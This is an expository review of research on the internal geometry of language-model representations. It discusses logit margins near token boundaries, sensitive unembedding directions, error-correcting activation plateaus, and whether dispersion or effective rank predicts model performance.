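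A model can also lower the dimension of its representations without erasing its input. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always give different last-token representations. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their representations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving two different prompts the same representation, and the paper proves that ordinary gradient descent preserves this property.

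The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover quantised models or those that use ReLU, such as OPT. No two prompts had the same representation in billions of comparisons across six models. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between representations grew with depth, though longer vectors could produce this growth without making the prompts easier to tell apart.

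Two representations can differ and still be hard for a later layer or a small classifier to separate. Cheng and colleagues' results concern this weaker kind of loss. Around the dimension peak, their classifiers became worse at identifying the words in the input, then improved in later layers. This recovery does not prove that the last token's vector had kept the words in a form the classifiers could not detect, because attention could have copied them again from earlier positions.

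Another possibility is that the late layers sort representations by the token they predict. Mudarisov and colleagues found that endpoints with the same top prediction were closer together on average in all six models. Cosine distance between endpoints also correlated with the difference between their predicted distributions. The correlation was 0.25 in Mistral-7B and reached 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

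Haim and McNamee tested this idea by changing the vectors. They gave 144 prompts, such as "Two months from May is", to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Moving the starting month's vector towards another month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Moving the last token's vector from the centroid of one predicted month towards that of another changed the answer mainly in the last third. Changing only the direction of the last token's vector still worked in these late layers, but changing only its length failed at every layer. This is strong evidence that the vector's direction in late layers controls the prediction in this task, which allows only twelve answers.

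Abrahao found that most of the variance near the output is usually among vectors that precede the same token, so the sorting by next token is far from complete. "Compression" near the output therefore seems to mean that the differences between predictions become easier to read, while much other variation remains.

### How much can depend on the last layer

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) found that a single layer can create an apparent trend. The study covers Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged the representations of stories about that emotion, subtracted the average over all stories, and removed directions that were prominent in neutral dialogues.

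The cosines between all pairs of emotions describe how a layer arranges them. Hollowell correlated these cosines between seven layers from the second half of each network and averaged the correlations. A high average means the arrangement changes little with depth. The base 27B model scored 0.949, while the other five scored 0.992 or 0.993. Larger base models therefore seemed less stable, and instruction tuning seemed to increase stability. Both differences exceeded the minimum of 0.01 that Hollowell set in advance.

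Both effects came from layer 45, the last layer of the base 27B model. Without that layer, the model scored 0.994, the effect of tuning vanished, and the effect of size changed sign. Six of the 21 pairs formed by the seven layers include layer 45, so its average correlation with the other layers must have been about 0.84. Hollowell extracted the vectors again with two different random seeds and found the same divergence, so it was a real property of the model.

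The last layers also distorted a comparison between the base and tuned versions. In the 27B models, the average difference between their emotion geometries was 0.0100 in the first third of the network and 0.0213 in the last third, which suggested that tuning had its largest effect near the output. But layers 44 and 45 accounted for more than 80% of the total difference across the last 15 layers. Without those two, the average for the last third fell to 0.0043, the lowest of the three thirds.

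The same concern applies to GPT-2's relative spread, since most of its fall from 0.63 to 0.29 came after layer 10. Changes confined to the last few layers still matter, because those layers produce the prediction, but averaging over "late layers" can make a sudden change look gradual. Hollowell recommends repeating any comparison between ranges of layers with one layer removed at a time.

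## How small changes near the output alter the predicted token

The final residual-stream vector can move without changing the predicted token, as long as no other token's logit becomes the highest. The distance to the nearest point where another token takes over seems to measure how fragile the prediction is, but it is closely tied to the model's confidence. Movements of the same size in different directions can also have very different effects on the output.

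### One region per token

Let u be the vector after the final normalisation, and let w₁ and w₂ be the unembedding columns of the two tokens with the highest logits. The logits are w₁ · u and w₂ · u, so the two tokens tie wherever (w₁ − w₂) · u = 0. These points form a flat boundary at right angles to w₁ − w₂. Boundaries of this kind divide the space into one region per token, except for tokens that can never have the highest logit. The distance from u to the boundary between the top two tokens is

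distance = (z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits and z₁ − z₂ is the logit margin. With logits of 5.0 and 4.4 and a difference of length 2 between the columns, the distance is 0.6/2, or 0.3. The runner-up's boundary is not always the nearest. If a third token has a logit of 4.2 and its column differs from the first by a vector of length 4, its boundary is only 0.8/4, or 0.2, away.

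Researchers often call these regions Voronoi cells. A Voronoi cell contains all the points closer to one centre than to any other. For a vector u and a column w, ‖u − w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖w‖² − 2w · u, so the nearest column is the one that maximises w · u − ½‖w‖². The nearest column is guaranteed to have the highest logit only if all columns have the same length. For example, if the columns are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the vector (1, 0) equals the first column, but the second has the higher logit (3 rather than 1).

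### Margins in a trained model

Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured margins in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with 32 layers, 2,560 dimensions and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The lengths of its unembedding columns vary by less than 5%, so the regions where it predicts each token should be close to Voronoi cells. Brett's "Voronoi margin" is the logit margin, not divided by ‖w₁ − w₂‖, so it is not a distance.

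The measurements cover 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text. The median margin was 1.03, and the model's top token matched the actual next token at 47.1% of positions. This share rose steeply with the margin:

| Logit margin | Positions | Top token correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 77,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 49,000 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 56,000 | 46.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 53,000 | 78.1% |
| Above 5 | 21,000 | 99.3% |

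These figures give an AUROC of about 0.78 if we count positions in the same band as ties. Many of these errors are probably reasonable continuations, as with high loss.

Rounding can hide small margins. The model normally runs in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, this format can represent only multiples of 0.03125, so a logit of 4.4 becomes 4.406. In bfloat16, the margins took only 223 distinct values. Brett repeated the final multiplication on the same hidden states in 32-bit precision and obtained 238,399 distinct values.

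*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* predicts that the share of positions with a margin below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. The corrected margins also fit this prediction almost perfectly (R² = 0.9997, compared with 0.927 before the correction). But this is weak evidence for any particular geometry, because any smooth distribution of margins with nonzero density at zero behaves this way.

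### Why the last-layer margin restates confidence

Under softmax, the logit margin equals log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest token probabilities, so it can be computed from them without the hidden state. The margin is also closely related to the loss. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability and the top one is correct, the loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.44 for m = 0.6 and 0.007 for m = 5.

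Brett found a rank correlation of 0.836 at layers 31 and 32 between the loss at each position and a penalty that is high where the margin is small. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, so the last-layer geometry is largely another measure of confidence. Brett did not divide the margin by ‖w₁ − w₂‖. Doing so could add some information, because tokens with similar uses tend to have similar columns. For the same margin, a vector would then lie further from the boundary between "happy" and "glad" than from the boundary between "happy" and "seven".

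The result reversed in earlier layers. When Brett applied the unembedding matrix to layers 24 to 28, the correlation with the final loss was −0.29, so positions with small margins there tended to have a lower final loss. Brett interprets this as ambiguity that the last layers resolve. Lombardo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix decodes earlier layers poorly, which could also explain the reversal.

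### What happened when training widened the margins

Brett also trained the model for 200 steps to widen its margins, adding one of two objectives to the usual next-token loss. The first rewarded a larger gap between the top two logits. The second aimed to make the top five candidates easier to tell apart, using Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in a vector affect the output probabilities.

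| Added objective and its weight | Median margin | Errors corrected | Correct predictions lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.03 | – | – | 47.1% |
| Margin, 0.3 | 1.57 | 16,680 | 7,910 | 50.5% |
| Margin, 1.0 | 1.93 | 16,719 | 39,108 | 38.4% |
| Fisher, 0.6 | 1.32 | 16,327 | 5,356 | 51.4% |
| Fisher, 2.0 | 1.63 | 15,350 | 5,842 | 50.8% |

The model with the widest median margin was the least accurate, so widening margins alone does not make predictions more accurate. Wider margins can also make the margin a worse predictor of errors. With the margin objective at a weight of 0.3, accuracy for predictions with margins between 1 and 2 fell from 46.6% to 37.5%.

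The number of corrected errors hardly depended on the objective or its weight. Brett interprets this as a ceiling on how many errors geometry alone can fix. A simpler explanation is that the next-token loss, which was the same in every run, produced most of the corrections. Brett ran no control without an added objective, used a single random seed, and measured results on the training text. The types of tokens that improved also fit the simpler explanation. At a Fisher weight of 0.6, 66% of the net gain came from punctuation, spaces and symbols such as @ and =, which this corpus uses for formatting. Average scores on six benchmarks stayed between 0.631 and 0.636, compared with 0.632 for the original model.

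### Equal movements with unequal effects

The distance to a boundary is the length of the shortest change that would alter the prediction, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a change in another direction. Suppose four tokens have the columns (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5), and u is (2, 0.1). The logits are 6.05, 5.95, −5.95 and −6.05. Adding 0.2 to the first coordinate changes every logit by 0.6 but leaves the margin at 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 from the second coordinate changes every logit by only 0.1, yet the second token overtakes the first.

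In this example, the unembedding matrix stretches the first coordinate direction most and the second least, so they have the largest and smallest singular values. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether real models show the same effect, using ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.

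Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces. In every model, the changes along the smallest singular directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but affected the predicted distribution and the loss several times as much.

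Two ways of measuring a change explain the difference:

D = Σ (δ − δ̄)²

F = ½ Σ p (δ − δ̄ₚ)²

Here δ is the change in a token's logit, p is its probability, δ̄ is the plain average change, and δ̄ₚ is the average weighted by probability. D counts every token equally, while F counts mainly the plausible ones. For small changes, F approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. In Xu's example, the text is "She poured the milk into the" and the next token is "cup" or "glass" with equal probability. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a D of 0.02 and an F of 0.005. The same change to two implausible tokens also gives a D of 0.02, but F is almost zero.

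A direction has a small singular value when tokens across the whole vocabulary differ little along it, but the few plausible next tokens may still differ there. Xu found that the smallest 5% of directions contained several times their proportional share of the squared length of the difference between the columns for the top two tokens. Most of this concentration also appeared in pairs of frequent tokens chosen without regard to context, and using the actual top two tokens increased it by a smaller amount.

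The large average effect comes from a minority of predictions. The smallest directions changed the predicted distribution more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of documents, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess loss. The effect still matters for compression, because removing the directions with the smallest singular values, the usual way to simplify a matrix, raised the loss more than removing random directions. When Xu ranked the directions by F instead and removed 10 or 20% of them, the loss rose less than it did with random removal in all ten models.

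Distance can also mislead at earlier layers. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, compared rewordings of a sentence with edits that changed its meaning. They matched pairs in which the two versions had moved the representation by nearly the same distance, within 10%. They then counted how often the change in meaning altered the output distribution at least twice as much as the rewording, as measured by KL divergence:

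| Model | Share of matched pairs | Layers with such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% | 32 of 32 |
| Gemma | 17.1% | 28 of 28 |
| Qwen | 12.6% | 27 of 28 |
| LLaMA | 5.8% | 22 of 32 |

These shares leave out pairs in which the rewording had the larger effect, so they understate how often equal distances have unequal effects.

Tanvir and Zhong also looked for 16 directions along which the output was much more sensitive around the edited sentences than around the rewordings. They then found the 16 directions along which the edits moved the representation most, relative to the rewordings. The two sets were almost unrelated. Their average cosine was 0.06 to 0.07, close to the 0.05 expected for random sets of 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

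A further test at layer 10 replaced part of one sentence's representation with the matching part from another sentence. Replacing the 16 sensitive directions changed the output by an average KL divergence of 3.79 when the other sentence had a different meaning, and by 0.003 when it was a rewording. Replacing everything except those directions still gave a divergence of 2.04 when the meanings differed, so the sensitive directions account for much of the effect but not all of it.

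### High variance and the prediction direction

Analyses of representations often begin with the directions of greatest variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares these with the prediction direction, the unembedding column of the token that the model chooses. In ten instruction-tuned models, the angle between them averaged 84 to 87 degrees over all layers, depending on the prompts, and was 73 to 82 degrees at the last layer. Guda proposes that most of the variation points away from the output because this protects the prediction.

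The nearly right angle is weak evidence for this, because even a random direction in 4,096 dimensions lies about 87 degrees from any given set of 12 directions. A right angle to the prediction direction also does little to prevent a change in the predicted token, because the choice of token depends on differences between columns. In the four-token example, moving u by 0.11 at right angles to (3, 0.5) leaves the first token's logit at 6.05 but raises the second token's logit above it.

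Guda's interventions confirm that such directions can change the prediction. After removing the prediction direction, Guda found the 12 directions in which the representations of various story openings differed most, and the next 16. As the model wrote, Guda used a fixed rotation to scramble one of these groups at each new token, about 70% of the way through the network. Scrambling the top 12 directions changed the first token in 64% of cases. The first change came at position 1.17 on average (counting the first token as 0), compared with 5.63 for the next 16 directions. In all ten models, scrambling the top 12 changed the text sooner.

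This difference in timing may be an effect of distance, because components that vary more are likely to be longer, and rotating a longer component moves the whole vector further.

Another experiment compared changes in direction with changes in length. It used the component left after removing the prediction direction and the high-variance groups, which spans thousands of dimensions. At an early layer, scrambling this component's direction while keeping its length changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 2.8. Halving its length gave only 0.047, a 60-fold difference. Scrambling also moved the component farther, by about 1.4 times its length, compared with half its length for halving. If the effect grew with the square of the distance, this would explain a factor of about 8. Direction therefore matters more than length here, partly because layers normalise their inputs, which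 undoes much of the halving.

### Plateaus and error correction

Later layers can absorb a disturbance before it reaches the output. Guda rotated the high-variance component once at an early layer, changing its direction by about 102 degrees. By the next-to-last layer, the component was within 2 degrees of its original direction in eight of the ten models. Some of this recovery may be dilution, because later layers add large updates that make the early disturbance a small part of the total.

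Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied this robustness in six models. They rotated a token's vector at layer 2 without changing its length, then measured how far this moved the vector at the next-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew rapidly as the rotations got larger. Researchers call the range with almost no effect an activation plateau.

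The two researchers wanted to know whether the plateau is narrower along meaningful directions, such as the average difference between sentences about men and women. They measured the angle at which the effect passed a threshold for pairs of such directions and for mixtures of the two, and fitted the curve

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of each direction at the threshold, scaled so that either direction alone reaches it at 1. With p = 2, a mixture leaves the plateau at the same distance as a single direction. With a higher p, the mixture must go further. The median p was 2.30 for meaningful directions and 2.02 for random ones. The difference was consistent but small, since with p = 2.3 an equal mixture must go only about 5% further than a single direction.

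They interpret this as evidence that layers suppress random interference while letting meaningful signals through. They acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as a general tendency of the layers to return vectors to the region of natural representations.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved vectors around a circle through a natural representation in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed. The output changed slowly near natural representations, and a barrier of rapid change separated one natural representation from another. Artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance usually had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938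 to 0.996.

Natural vectors also grew longer from layer to layer, while many artificial ones shrank at first and then grew at the same rate as the natural ones. Some of these experiments removed all earlier text except the marker at the beginning, so attention could not restore the original vector from other words. This makes active correction by the remaining layers a more likely explanation here than in Guda's experiment.

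These AUROC values don't measure how well wrong answers can be detected, because wrong answers also come from natural representations. An error can be just as stable as a correct answer. In Rana's experiment, most wrong answers lay nearest their own centroids, which suggests that many errors don't happen because a vector fell just short of the right region.

### How disturbances travel through the layers

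A Jacobian matrix describes how a small change in each coordinate at one layer alters each coordinate at the next. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect over the whole network. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) does this for three models and calculates the effective rank of the product from its squared singular values. The effective rank was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. In the untrained OLMo model, it was about 4,006 for the last layer alone but only about 326 for the whole network. Training then reduced the whole-network value by a factor of about eight.

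Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. The effective rank doesn't establish this, because it depends on how much each direction is amplified relative to the others. If a network amplified one direction by a factor of 100 and passed the other 4,095 through unchanged, the effective rank would be about 20, even though every direction survived. The calculation also stops before the unembedding matrix. Xu found that a small movement there can matter more than a large one.

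The amount of correction depends on where the disturbance occurs. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so part of any disturbance passes straight through. In Llama, the size of the layer's own contribution relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones, so late layers pass on more of a disturbance unchanged. A disturbance near the output also has fewer layers left to correct it, and plateaus become less pronounced when fewer layers remain. A model can therefore be robust to changes at layer 2 even if its last-layer vector is so close to a token boundary that a tiny change alters the prediction.

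## Whether geometry predicts a model's overall performance

Geometry might also predict a model's overall performance, measured by its loss on ordinary text or its accuracy on a set of questions. Two research groups tested this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that more widely spread representations go with better predictions. The other trained 108 models and found no geometric measure that reliably predicts performance.

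### Dispersion and perplexity

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, make the strongest case for a link. Their measure covers all pairs of representations in a set:

dispersion = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

Groups A and B together have an average cosine of 0.83, so their dispersion is 0.17. Like average cosine, dispersion depends on the shared mean as well as on the spread.

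The main experiment used 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens. For each segment, the researchers took a representation from the last layer and computed the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. They sorted the segments by perplexity, split them into groups of about 100, and measured how dispersed the representations were within groups from across the perplexity range. Groups with lower perplexity were more dispersed. The pattern appeared in ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, on Wikipedia, news and biomedical articles. In the one model they examined layer by layer, the pattern was unclear in the early layers and grew stronger with depth.

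Differences in the model's confidence could explain much of this pattern. Near the output, confident predictions of different tokens require vectors in different directions, while uncertain predictions tend to favour the same common words, so their vectors are closer together. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The type of text could also contribute. For example, if the hardest Wikipedia segments were mostly tables and lists of names, that alone would make their representations similar.

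The researchers also tested whether dispersion grows among similar contexts during training, or only because unrelated texts move apart. They found 500 ten-token phrases that each occur at least 100 times in a Wikipedia data set, and treated the text before 100 occurrences of each phrase as a cluster of similar contexts. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B further on the same data set. As the loss fell, contexts moved farther from their cluster's centroid, and the centroids moved farther apart. Every context in a cluster precedes the same token, so the growth within clusters is the opposite of neural collapse and fits Abrahao's view that this variation stores context. But the contexts came from text the model was trained on up to five times, so some of the growth may reflect memorisation.

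### Training representations to spread out

If dispersion helps a model predict, then increasing it during training should lower perplexity. Li and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average cosine distance d from the usual loss:

total loss = next-token loss − λd

The weight λ controls how strongly training pushes representations apart. Each model was GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on either Wikipedia text alone or a mixture of Wikipedia and Python code. With the mixture, d was computed only over pairs of one Wikipedia vector and one code vector. The table gives perplexity after 1,000 steps.

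| Learning rate | Wikipedia alone, without and with the term | Wikipedia in the mixture | Code in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3, 108.2 | 171.7, 158.8 | 23.8, 22.3 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7, 93.6 | 175.7, 150.2 | 22.8, 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0, 82.0 | 166.9, 155.2 | 22.1, 20.5 |

The term helped in every case. On Wikipedia alone, it helped least at the learning rate that already worked best, lowering perplexity by only 1.2%. A thousand steps in that setting cover about 33 million tokens, so the experiment shows faster early learning but not whether a fully trained model would be better.

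Li and colleagues also reversed the term to squeeze representations together. At the best learning rate, this raised perplexity from 83.0 to 101.7. Some dispersion is necessary, since a model with identical last-layer vectors would make the same prediction everywhere. This does not show that ordinary differences in dispersion between models cause differences in performance, and they acknowledge that they have not settled causality.

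Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, provide a longer test with a different term:

log Σ exp(−θ / πτ)

Here θ is the angle between two token vectors from the same text, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all pairs. Nearly parallel pairs dominate the sum, so the term affects them most. The term applies to every layer. In full pre-training, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.17 points, or 3.3% of the original score, which Liu and colleagues call a modest improvement.

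They developed the term after finding that token vectors become more parallel with depth in small models, but less so in large ones. Four models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward networks showed the same trend. Their main measure is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine similarity. This ignores the size of the change, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 over the layers scores the same as a rise from 0.10 to 0.99.

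### Question sets with a chosen share of correct answers

Li and colleagues next tested whether dispersion tracks accuracy. They had three Llama models answer questions from MMLU and another multiple-choice test, ARC-Challenge, and used the answer keys to separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones. They then assembled sets of 100 questions, varying the share answered correctly from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Dispersion rose with the share of correct answers. For the model with 8 billion parameters (8B) on MMLU, it went from 0.080 when every answer was wrong to 0.140 when every answer was right.

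Eleven steadily rising points look like strong evidence, but they contain little more information than three numbers. If a share s of the answers is right, the expected dispersion is

D = s²·D(right, right) + (1 − s)²·D(wrong, wrong) + 2s(1 − s)·D(right, wrong)

where each term on the right contains the average distance for that kind of pair. The sets with 0%, 50% and 100% correct answers give distances of 0.080 for two wrong answers, 0.140 for two right ones and 0.127 for one of each. Putting these into the formula reproduces the other eight points to within 0.002. The experiment therefore shows that questions the model gets right are less alike, on average, than questions it gets wrong.

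Li and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion to find likely errors. But dispersion is measured over a set of questions, and the experiment used labels to form the sets. One could instead score each question by its average distance from the rest of the pool. In a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this score would average 0.133 for right answers and 0.104 for wrong ones. Whether it could flag individual errors depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap, which cannot be determined from the averages for whole sets.

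The mix of topics could also produce the difference. Suppose the average distance is 0.05 between questions on the same subject and 0.15 between questions on different subjects. If right answers are spread evenly over four subjects, their dispersion is 0.125. If 85% of wrong answers fall in one subject and 5% in each of the others, their dispersion is 0.077. These values are close to the measured ones, although right and wrong answers within a subject do not differ in this example. MMLU has 57 subjects and real errors are probably less concentrated, so topic mix may explain only part of the effect. The experiment did not compare right and wrong answers within each subject, which would settle the question.

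*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measured angular dispersion in three multilingual models that processed text in African languages. Differences between languages accounted for 48 to 58% of the variation in dispersion, compared with 8 to 15% for effective rank. A set with more languages could therefore have a different average dispersion for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Li and colleagues tested each language separately, so language mix doesn't explain their results, but subject mix might have a similar effect.

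The predicted answer could also be a cause, because a model that picks the same letter whenever it is unsure will have similar last-layer vectors for its errors. Li and colleagues compared dispersion with perplexity, which hardly changed with accuracy (in the 8B model, it was 4.42 for sets of questions answered all wrong and 4.53 for sets answered all right). They concluded that dispersion contains information beyond next-token confidence. But they measured the perplexity of the question's text, which shows how predictable the wording is. A fair comparison would use the model's confidence in its answer.

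The pattern was weaker outside multiple-choice tests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, dispersion in the 3B model rose only from 0.716 to 0.727, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

In a further test, the researchers used a labelled fifth of MMLU to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from dispersion, chose the type of curve using another tenth, and applied it to the remaining questions. The estimates were off by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on average. Assuming that the remaining questions have the same accuracy as the labelled fifth should do better, because with about 14,000 questions the error would average less than one point. Dispersion would be more useful if the curve also worked on a new data set with a different accuracy, but this test did not examine that. The version that Li and colleagues published in 2026 accordingly presents dispersion as a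 sign of relative difficulty, not as a calibrated predictor of accuracy.

### Models with controlled differences

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared models instead of texts. They trained 108 small models based on OLMo, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. Models of the same size differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate or number of training tokens. They mostly analyzed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a percentage of its maximum, but also examined last-token representations from the last layer.

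Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40 to 80%. The training settings explain much of this:

- Batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each update. Larger batches gave a higher effective rank, while the loss first fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches frequent tokens dominate the updates and push many unembedding vectors in similar directions.
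- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Stronger decay raised the effective rank in all sizes. The two smallest sizes nevertheless had their lowest loss with weak decay, while larger models did better with somewhat more.
- Keeping the final learning rate at 10% of its peak raised both the effective rank and the loss.
- More training tokens raised the effective rank and lowered the loss. These runs also used larger batches, which could have raised the rank by themselves.

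To separate geometry from these settings, the researchers calculated several correlations between each measure and the loss on held-out text:

| Measure | Raw rank correlation with loss | After removing linear effects of size and token count | Partial correlation, all settings controlled | Added R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding: effective rank | −0.699 | −0.209 | −0.130 | −0.003 |
| Unembedding: average cosine | 0.601 | 0.233 | −0.170 | 0.001 |
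| Unembedding: partition-function isotropy | −0.241 | −0.155 | −0.280 | 0.029 |
| Representations: effective rank | 0.773 | −0.008 | −0.122 | 0.009 |
| Representations: average cosine | 0.388 | −0.174 | −0.033 | −0.001 |

Added R² is the share of the variation in loss across held-out models that a measure explains beyond what their size, computing budget and token count explain. A negative value means the measure made predictions worse. The effective rank of representations has the highest raw correlation with loss. A higher rank goes with a higher loss, which is the opposite of what one would expect if spreading out helped. Controlling linearly for size and token count removes almost all of this correlation. Average cosine is one minus dispersion, so its raw correlation of 0.388 agrees with the findings of Li and colleagues, but it also nearly vanishes after controlling for these settings.

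Results were less uniform for performance after fine-tuning. Effective rank of representations added 0.071 to R² when predicting a model's loss after fine-tuning on Python code, but only 0.030 after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages. For text unlike the training data, a model's ordinary loss predicted performance better than effective rank did. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that none of the measures reliably predicts downstream performance.

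A low partial correlation shows that someone who already knows how a model was trained learns little more about its performance from these measures. It does not prove that geometry has no effect. If larger batches improve a model by changing its geometry, controlling for batch size removes that effect along with any coincidental correlation.

Model size may also matter. The partial correlation between the unembedding matrix's effective rank and loss was close to zero for the two smallest sizes, around −0.24 for the next three, and −0.483 for the largest, where it was statistically significant. The evidence for this trend is weak because there were only 18 models per size, but geometry might predict performance better in models with billions of parameters.

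### Small models that get worse late in training

The performance of some small Pythia models declines towards the end of training. Earlier researchers attributed this decline to the low effective rank of the models' unembedding matrices, because the decline and the low rank occurred together. A small model's hidden state has few dimensions, and a low-rank unembedding matrix effectively uses even fewer of them to score the vocabulary.

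Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that attention and the feed-forward network ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. When they trained it with smaller batches on 8 billion tokens, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss still did not rise.

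Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause the problem. But this low-rank model was trained on far fewer tokens than Pythia's roughly 300 billion, so low rank could still do harm in much longer training. The model's rank also fell gradually, whereas Pythia's dropped suddenly. A sudden drop might still be a useful warning sign even if it isn't the cause.

Low effective rank did seem to hurt performance when the researchers rounded the weights to save memory. The smallest models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss and a very low effective rank before rounding, but performed badly afterwards.

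### Why the two findings are compatible

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the text, while Kulkarni and colleagues kept the test text fixed and varied the model. A relation can hold in the first kind of comparison and fail in the second. Li and colleagues' own results on QuAIL, a reading test, provide an example:

| Model | Dispersion, all answers wrong | Dispersion, all answers right |
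|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3B | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| Llama 8B | 0.066 | 0.089 |

Within each model, right answers are more dispersed than wrong ones. But the smallest model's wrong answers are more dispersed than the largest model's right ones, so dispersion would be a poor way to choose between these models.

Li and colleagues propose a geometric score for choosing between models, based on distances in the unembedding matrix. For mathematics, the score is the average distance between digits plus the average distance between digits and everyday words. They report that it ranks Qwen models perfectly by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The ranking is perfect among models of the same size, but across all eight models they list, the rank correlation is only 0.43 with Euclidean distance and 0.14 with cosine distance. Across 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the score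 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with mathematics accuracy and 0.95 with coding accuracy. Anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps, would correlate with rising accuracy in this way.

Performance can also improve greatly without a matching change in dispersion. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had about the same pattern of cosines across layers as ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Such training raised the 14B model's MATH accuracy from 55.6% to 93.9%, according to Li and colleagues' list.

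Geometry also doesn't change in one direction as a model learns. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes an early collapse in OLMo and Pythia models, followed by a large expansion and then compression. The same effective rank can therefore occur at different stages of training. Li and colleagues left out the first 120,000 steps of OLMo-7B, which may have made the relation look simpler. According to *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, small Pythia models gradually lose the alignment between late-layer geometry and the unembedding matrix even while their loss improves. Removing a few dominant directions restores the alignment, so the useful structure is still present, but those directions hide it from the measurement.

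The training terms change the geometry directly while keeping the model's size fixed, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues made no such interventions. Spreading representations apart could slightly improve a particular model even if dispersion is useless for comparing models that differ in many other ways.

### Forecasting performance on unfamiliar data

Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of a network's representations of familiar data predicts failure on unfamiliar data. They studied only image classifiers and describe extending the work to language as an open challenge. They trained networks such as ResNet and VGG on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with various learning rates and amounts of weight decay. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of images from other classes.

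The networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 but differed widely on the new classes. Two properties of the familiar classes predicted these differences well. One was the effective dimension of the classes. The other, called utility, is low when a network has compressed the variation within classes more than it needs to. Both appear in a formula for the number of dimensions that a random projection needs to keep P classes separable:

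N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension, R is the spread within classes relative to their centres, and Ψ is the utility, between 0 and 1. A lower D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it was associated with worse results on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a lower D have kept only the features that the original task required. These are correlations, so weight decay or the learning rate could affect both the geometry and the transfer to new classes.

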